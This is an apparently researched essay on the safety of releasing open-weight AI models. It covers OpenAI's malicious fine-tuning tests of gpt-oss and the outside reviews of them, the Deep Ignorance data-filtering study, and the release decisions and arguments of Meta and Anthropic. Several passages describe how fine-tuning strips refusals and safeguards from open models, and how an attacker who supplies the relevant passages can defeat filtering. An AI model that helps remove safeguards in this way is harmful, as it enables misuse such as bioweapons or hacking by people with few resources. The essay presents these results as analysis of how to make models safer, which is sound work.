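SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out while OpenAI was still making its comparison. OpenAI added them and judged them competitive with its altered model, so within weeks gpt-oss looked less like an advance.

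### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. In October 2025 METR published an account of its part, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve under a nondisclosure agreement. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

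METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, either additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities. It first saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six, including a check of ProtocolQA, a test whose earlier version had overstated the models' scores.

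The sixth was that OpenAI should define clearly what makes a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" and has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them. This is a serious gap, because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the finding that o3 and gpt-oss were below High depended heavily on their trouble spotting mistakes in lab procedures. Outsiders can't tell how much better a model would have to get at this before OpenAI kept its weights private.

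METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the hypothetical attacker. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone with few resources could then misuse.

### Four verdicts

Safety writers mostly liked the testing and disagreed about the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had done "a lot right" by fine-tuning the model, obtaining useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it rejected. He also complained that OpenAI had promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, broken the promise and then quietly dropped it. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, dislikes the open release of frontier models but thought OpenAI had handled this one about as responsibly as possible,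 which he called "a very low bar". He doubted that gpt-oss would be much more useful to a bioterrorist than the unmonitored models already available, though he thought those could enable an attack.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tentatively supported the release. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025), he guessed that it would kill about 2,000 people in expectation through bioterrorism but save more in the long run. The expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse the release strongly. Redwood would probably use the model in its research.

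He did not explain how he reached 2,000 or what period it covered. The figure is a fiftieth of the 100,000 deaths a year he had estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* for a world with open models that substantially help amateurs make bioweapons. One reason for the difference is that gpt-oss may not be that capable. He put the chance that it would count as High in hindsight at 25%, compared with 35% for o3. The other is that comparable open models already existed. He said the toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models, or if the others were at least as careful.

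Greenblatt thought the tests showed fairly convincingly that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models. But he didn't think they ruled out High capability, and he thought the overall level of risk mattered more if companies are to avoid a race to the bottom.

Some readers thought Greenblatt was too worried. One said that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss for benchmarks, and that the model did poorly on less familiar tests, invented facts at an absurd rate, and therefore posed almost no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible. Another reader, who had worked in a laboratory, said that benchmarks miss much of what growing a virus requires, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample, and that nobody really knew how much risk these models posed. That uncertainty applies equally to Greenblatt's figure of 2,000 and OpenAI's reassurance.

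In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's testing but called the release "a huge mistake". He considered fine-tuning a mandatory part of testing an open model, and said that Meta and DeepSeek had released theirs without visibly asking what an attacker could do with them. He thought OpenAI's two tests were the right rule for a company set on publishing, provided a bad result would really have stopped the release.

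### Small steps and fast followers

One of his doubts was about the comparison with other open models. OpenAI had released a smaller, cheaper and more effective model because it was not much more effective than those already available, and the next developer could justify a release in the same way.

Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 100 on some scale of danger, and each new release is allowed to score 5% higher than the last. If each one does, the tenth will score about 163, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Real test scores don't measure danger this neatly, but OpenAI's lead on TroubleshootingBench was much larger than 5%.

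Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning themselves and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. A fixed limit like OpenAI's High threshold would stop the climb in risk, but only if every developer had one. Outsiders can check such a limit only if the company publishes it.

Mowshowitz conceded that a small step by OpenAI might not matter if Meta and the Chinese companies were going to publish ever stronger models anyway. But he expected the release to help those companies a lot, and this was his main objection. gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full, so a rival can cheaply generate large amounts of it and train its own model on it, a technique called distillation. Rivals can also study the model for clues to OpenAI's training methods. He predicted that Chinese companies would do both, that the gap with American models would narrow, and that people would then cite the narrower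 gap as proof that US restrictions on chip exports had failed.

He acknowledged that nobody would build on gpt-oss if it wasn't good enough, and many early users were disappointed by how little it knew outside science and programming. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two open Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched closed models released four and five months earlier on short hacking tasks, a smaller lag than it had measured in 2025. This narrowing fits Mowshowitz's forecast but is weak evidence for his explanation, since Chinese developers were also improving through their own research. Greenblatt's approval rests on the value of extra safety research and Mowshowitz's condemnation on the help to rivals, both of which are hard to measure.

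### Making open models harder to misuse

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and said developers would need new safeguards to keep releasing them safely. One possible safeguard is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch.

OpenAI had tried a version of this. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology, reusing the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. These steps made no clear difference, since with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had its biology data halved. Greenblatt had hoped for much lower virology scores.

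*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported a much better result that same month. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A keyword search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total, from the main training set. For the last stage of training, they also tried a milder filter, in which a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

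The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

The filtered models still resisted when the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text and adjusting the weights over 10,000 rounds. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred rounds. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

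The protection has clear limits:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics helped with this, but no combination survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.
- The attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend thousands of times more, and nobody has shown that filtering would hold against such a budget.
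- The models were small and weak for their size, and the test was of factual knowledge. A larger model might work out what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues answered the first point by noting that anyone who can find the dangerous documents can also read them without an AI. This is less reassuring if, as Gopal and colleagues argued in 2023, an AI that patiently explains hard material makes it easier to use.

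Filtering worked for them but not for OpenAI. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suspect that the details of the filter matter, but say that developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison. OpenAI did not disclose how much data its filter removed.

That paper sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracing altered copies of a model. Its list of co-writers shows how the debate had moved, since it includes both Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper arguing that some models would be too risky to publish, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the reply on marginal risk. Casper and his co-writers accept that nobody can recall a published model such as gpt-oss-120b, which people were by then downloading more than three million times a month. But they treat open models as permanent,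 with benefits for research and for spreading power. They also accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so they aim to make misuse harder.

Casper said in late 2025 that there had been very limited progress on training methods that resist tampering, and that a quick search of Hugging Face had found about 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

He also described a "big adoption gap" in the kind of testing OpenAI had done. Research had repeatedly shown that tampering works, but few developers were testing their own models against it before release. He and his colleagues checked what the makers of popular open models disclosed and found little consistent or detailed reporting. Some companies may test without disclosing it, so outsiders cannot tell which releases were careful.

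Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score on hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If open models trail them by four or five months, the finding that gpt-oss was poor at hacking could reassure people about open models only until about spring 2026.

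## Did Meta and other developers come to accept the safety argument?

Six days before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Meta, which safety advocates had protested against, seemed to be growing cautious just as OpenAI was returning to open weights. But Meta's actions over the next fifteen months make it hard to believe that the advocates had persuaded it. Persuading Meta would have lent their argument some support, because few companies knew more about publishing large models.

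### What Zuckerberg committed Meta to

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future". He said it would spread the benefits widely and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Safety critics warned that people had already used open models to make deepfakes and that the models might later cause much worse harm. TIME reported that he dismissed most such concerns as unfounded.

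Zuckerberg made two other remarks that year, which Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. He said that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, so giving Llama away did not cut into its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He also said on a podcast that a model might not be safe to release openly if what AI could do changed significantly.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that senior members of Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, including its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and developing a closed one. M.G. Siegler, who quoted the report on his site Spyglass, noted that nothing was settled. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because it did poorly in internal tests. A spokesperson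 said that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged" and that the company had never released everything it developed.

In his 30 July letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI surpassing human intelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible. He then warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to work hard to reduce them and be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence, he repeated his usual view that a free society requires giving people as much power as possible.

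This commits Meta to very little. Zuckerberg did not say that Meta would stop publishing weights, and he did not name a model he would withhold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish, or a test for that ability. He also did not specify the safety concerns. In the letter, "replacing large swaths of society" describes a use of AI that Zuckerberg rejects, not a danger of open weights, although Nolan listed it among those concerns. Zuckerberg had already expressed much the same caution on the podcast in 2024.

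### Safety or sales?

Meta's business was changing at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (December 2025) reported that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a paid model, which might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Zuckerberg's commercial argument for openness had been that Meta didn't sell access to its models.

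Meta released the closed model Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* described Muse Spark as leading on some health and image-related tests but falling short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks on its own. Coding and agentic work are the abilities that matter most for hacking, so Muse Spark was unlikely to be the first Meta model too dangerous to release openly, at least because of hacking risks. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that many developers saw the closed release as a loss. He understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it.

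Meta returned to open weights within months. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, under the same permissive licence as gpt-oss. It also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, and suggested that the company was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the return to market conditions, because running AI had become expensive and business customers wanted control over their models.

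Zuckerberg gave his own reasons in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay Meta published the same day. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new lab was operating. He did not say that a safety concern had caused the pause or that a new safeguard had ended it. The essay is better evidence about Meta's motives than anything in the 2025 letter, and it counts against the idea that Meta had accepted its critics' case.

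The commercial explanation also has a weakness. It fits whatever Meta does, since Meta could close a model to sell access or open one to undercut rivals. But it accounts for the timing of both changes, and the safety explanation accounts for neither.

### Safety as a balance of power

The 2026 essay acknowledged more danger than the 2024 one. Zuckerberg accepted that releasing capable models carries risks, but thought the greatest danger would come from leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. His position was now closer to saying that open release is harmful but worthwhile than to saying it is harmless. He told the news site Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

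He argued that capabilities are dangerous when only a few people have them. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the holes in their own systems. He was less confident about biological weapons. He said that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely had, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Meanwhile, he wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. Greenblatt had also favoured a physical control, DNA screening. But a change of strategy after the first attack would come too late for weights already published, as would Alexander's plan to wait.

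Casey Newton raised a similar objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He wrote that Zuckerberg never explained how he would handle a harm that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also observed that Zuckerberg's proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests. For example, legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the work of stronger rivals.

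Anthony Aguirre, who runs the safety organisation Future of Life Institute, said little about open weights in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than people, and called for a pause on advanced AI. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future thought Zuckerberg was right about open source, but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

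### Open the second-best model

By autumn Meta was deciding model by model whether to publish the weights. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, through its own service. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 that it had promised.

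Wang said Meta was keeping Muse Wonder closed because it generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is the closest any Meta leader came to the safety argument, though Wang did not say how much security mattered. Kitson contrasted his statement with Zuckerberg's recent remark that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, which Meta was now doing itself.

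Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the 816-billion-parameter model received extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and that it met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Checking a model against stated thresholds before release is part of what Seger and colleagues asked for in 2023. But the important result is how the model behaves after someone has undone its safety training. Meta promised a full evaluation report later, by which time anyone could have downloaded the weights.

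The release also makes it harder to believe that safety was the reason for closing the original Muse Spark in April. Six months later, Meta gave away an improved version and described only one new protection, which users can remove.

Meta could fairly have said that the marginal risk was small. Lambert (2026), who supports open models, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, but ranked it behind the leading Chinese ones. He counted more than 20 Chinese open models that had been better than the best Western model before that week. Mowshowitz had objected to this kind of argument in the case of gpt-oss, because each developer can point to the others.

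### Amodei before and after Kimi K3

Anthropic has never published the weights of its main models. On 25 July 2023, a week after the release of Llama 2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the Senate subcommittee whose leaders had written to Meta about the leak. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that AI could already supply some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably, and might supply all of them within two or three years. He warned that malicious users could repurpose open models if powerful enough ones appeared. He asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release and to protect trained models from theft and "uncontrolled release".

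When questioned at the hearing, he called the risks of existing models "relatively limited" and said that, on a narrow view, he was not sure he objected to them, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. But he did object to the move towards ever larger open models, which he said were "going down a very dangerous path". He wanted senators to challenge supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not get around. The other two witnesses used harsher comparisons. Yoshua Bengio repeated a colleague's question about whether anyone would open-source nuclear bombs if they were software, and Stuart Russell said that a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets would surely share the liability for a bomb.

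On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it approached the performance of the best closed American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. Amodei mentioned reports that officials might also ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

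The industry replied on 24 July with the letter that Alexander later discussed, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and EleutherAI, the research group behind the *Deep Ignorance* work on filtering. OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign. The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability, and because a wide community of researchers can find faults and develop safeguards.

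On 27 July Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which could happen whether or not anyone published the weights. His second concern was misuse and badly aligned models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce these risks, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

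He made three proposals:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree to them out of self-interest.

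Amodei also disputed what he took to be the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

He somewhat overstated the letter, which says that defenders need comparable models, not that they will always win. But his example exposes a gap in the letter's case for defenders, which is entirely about computer security, where a fix can spread in hours, and never mentions biology. Zuckerberg discussed biology two weeks later, but the faster approvals he proposed would still leave a long delay.

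### Would Amodei's conditions amount to a ban?

Critics accused Amodei of wanting to ban open models to protect his business. One of them, White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios.

The first half of the accusation depends on what the tests measure. If they measure what a model can do once its refusals are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a closed model with dangerous abilities might still pass because its developer controls access to it, while an open model with the same abilities would fail. The same rule would then apply to both kinds of model but, above some level of ability, allow only closed ones. Amodei did not specify that level. He wanted to use testing to determine whether open models can be made safe enough, and cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. Until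 such methods work, his third proposal would probably prevent the release of the most capable open models, though it would exempt weaker models made by startups and universities.

His proposals also suit Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and Quartz (2026) reported that a month earlier the company had complained to the Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack". But he opposed banning Chinese models, which would have protected American AI companies most directly. His 2023 testimony shows that he held most of these views long before Kimi K3 was a commercial threat, but Anthropic was already selling a closed model then, so the testimony isn't evidence that he held them against his interests.

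### What a release policy is evidence of

Each chief executive's view of what is safe suits his company's business. That is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't refute them. Even if Anthropic profits when people believe that biology favours attackers, and Meta profits when people believe that concentrated power is dangerous, both claims may be true.

For the same reason, release decisions are poor evidence that developers accepted the safety argument. Between 2024 and 2026, Meta stopped publishing its best models, then published its second-best. It cited no new finding about whether open weights are dangerous when it discussed these changes. OpenAI and Google signed a letter praising open weights but kept their own strongest models closed. A company's policy is also poor evidence of what its staff believe. Newton noted that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, joined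 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government for a way to slow development, shortly before Zuckerberg warned that even a month's delay could be costly.

A decision reveals more about a company's views when it goes against the company's interests. In August 2026, as Newton also reported, OpenAI suspended some of its internal work with Astra, an unreleased model, because the model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. That delayed a product OpenAI wanted to sell. Meta could produce similar evidence because it has given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them. If they blocked a model that Zuckerberg wanted to publish and explained why, outsiders would learn more about Meta's view of the risks than they have from any of his essays.
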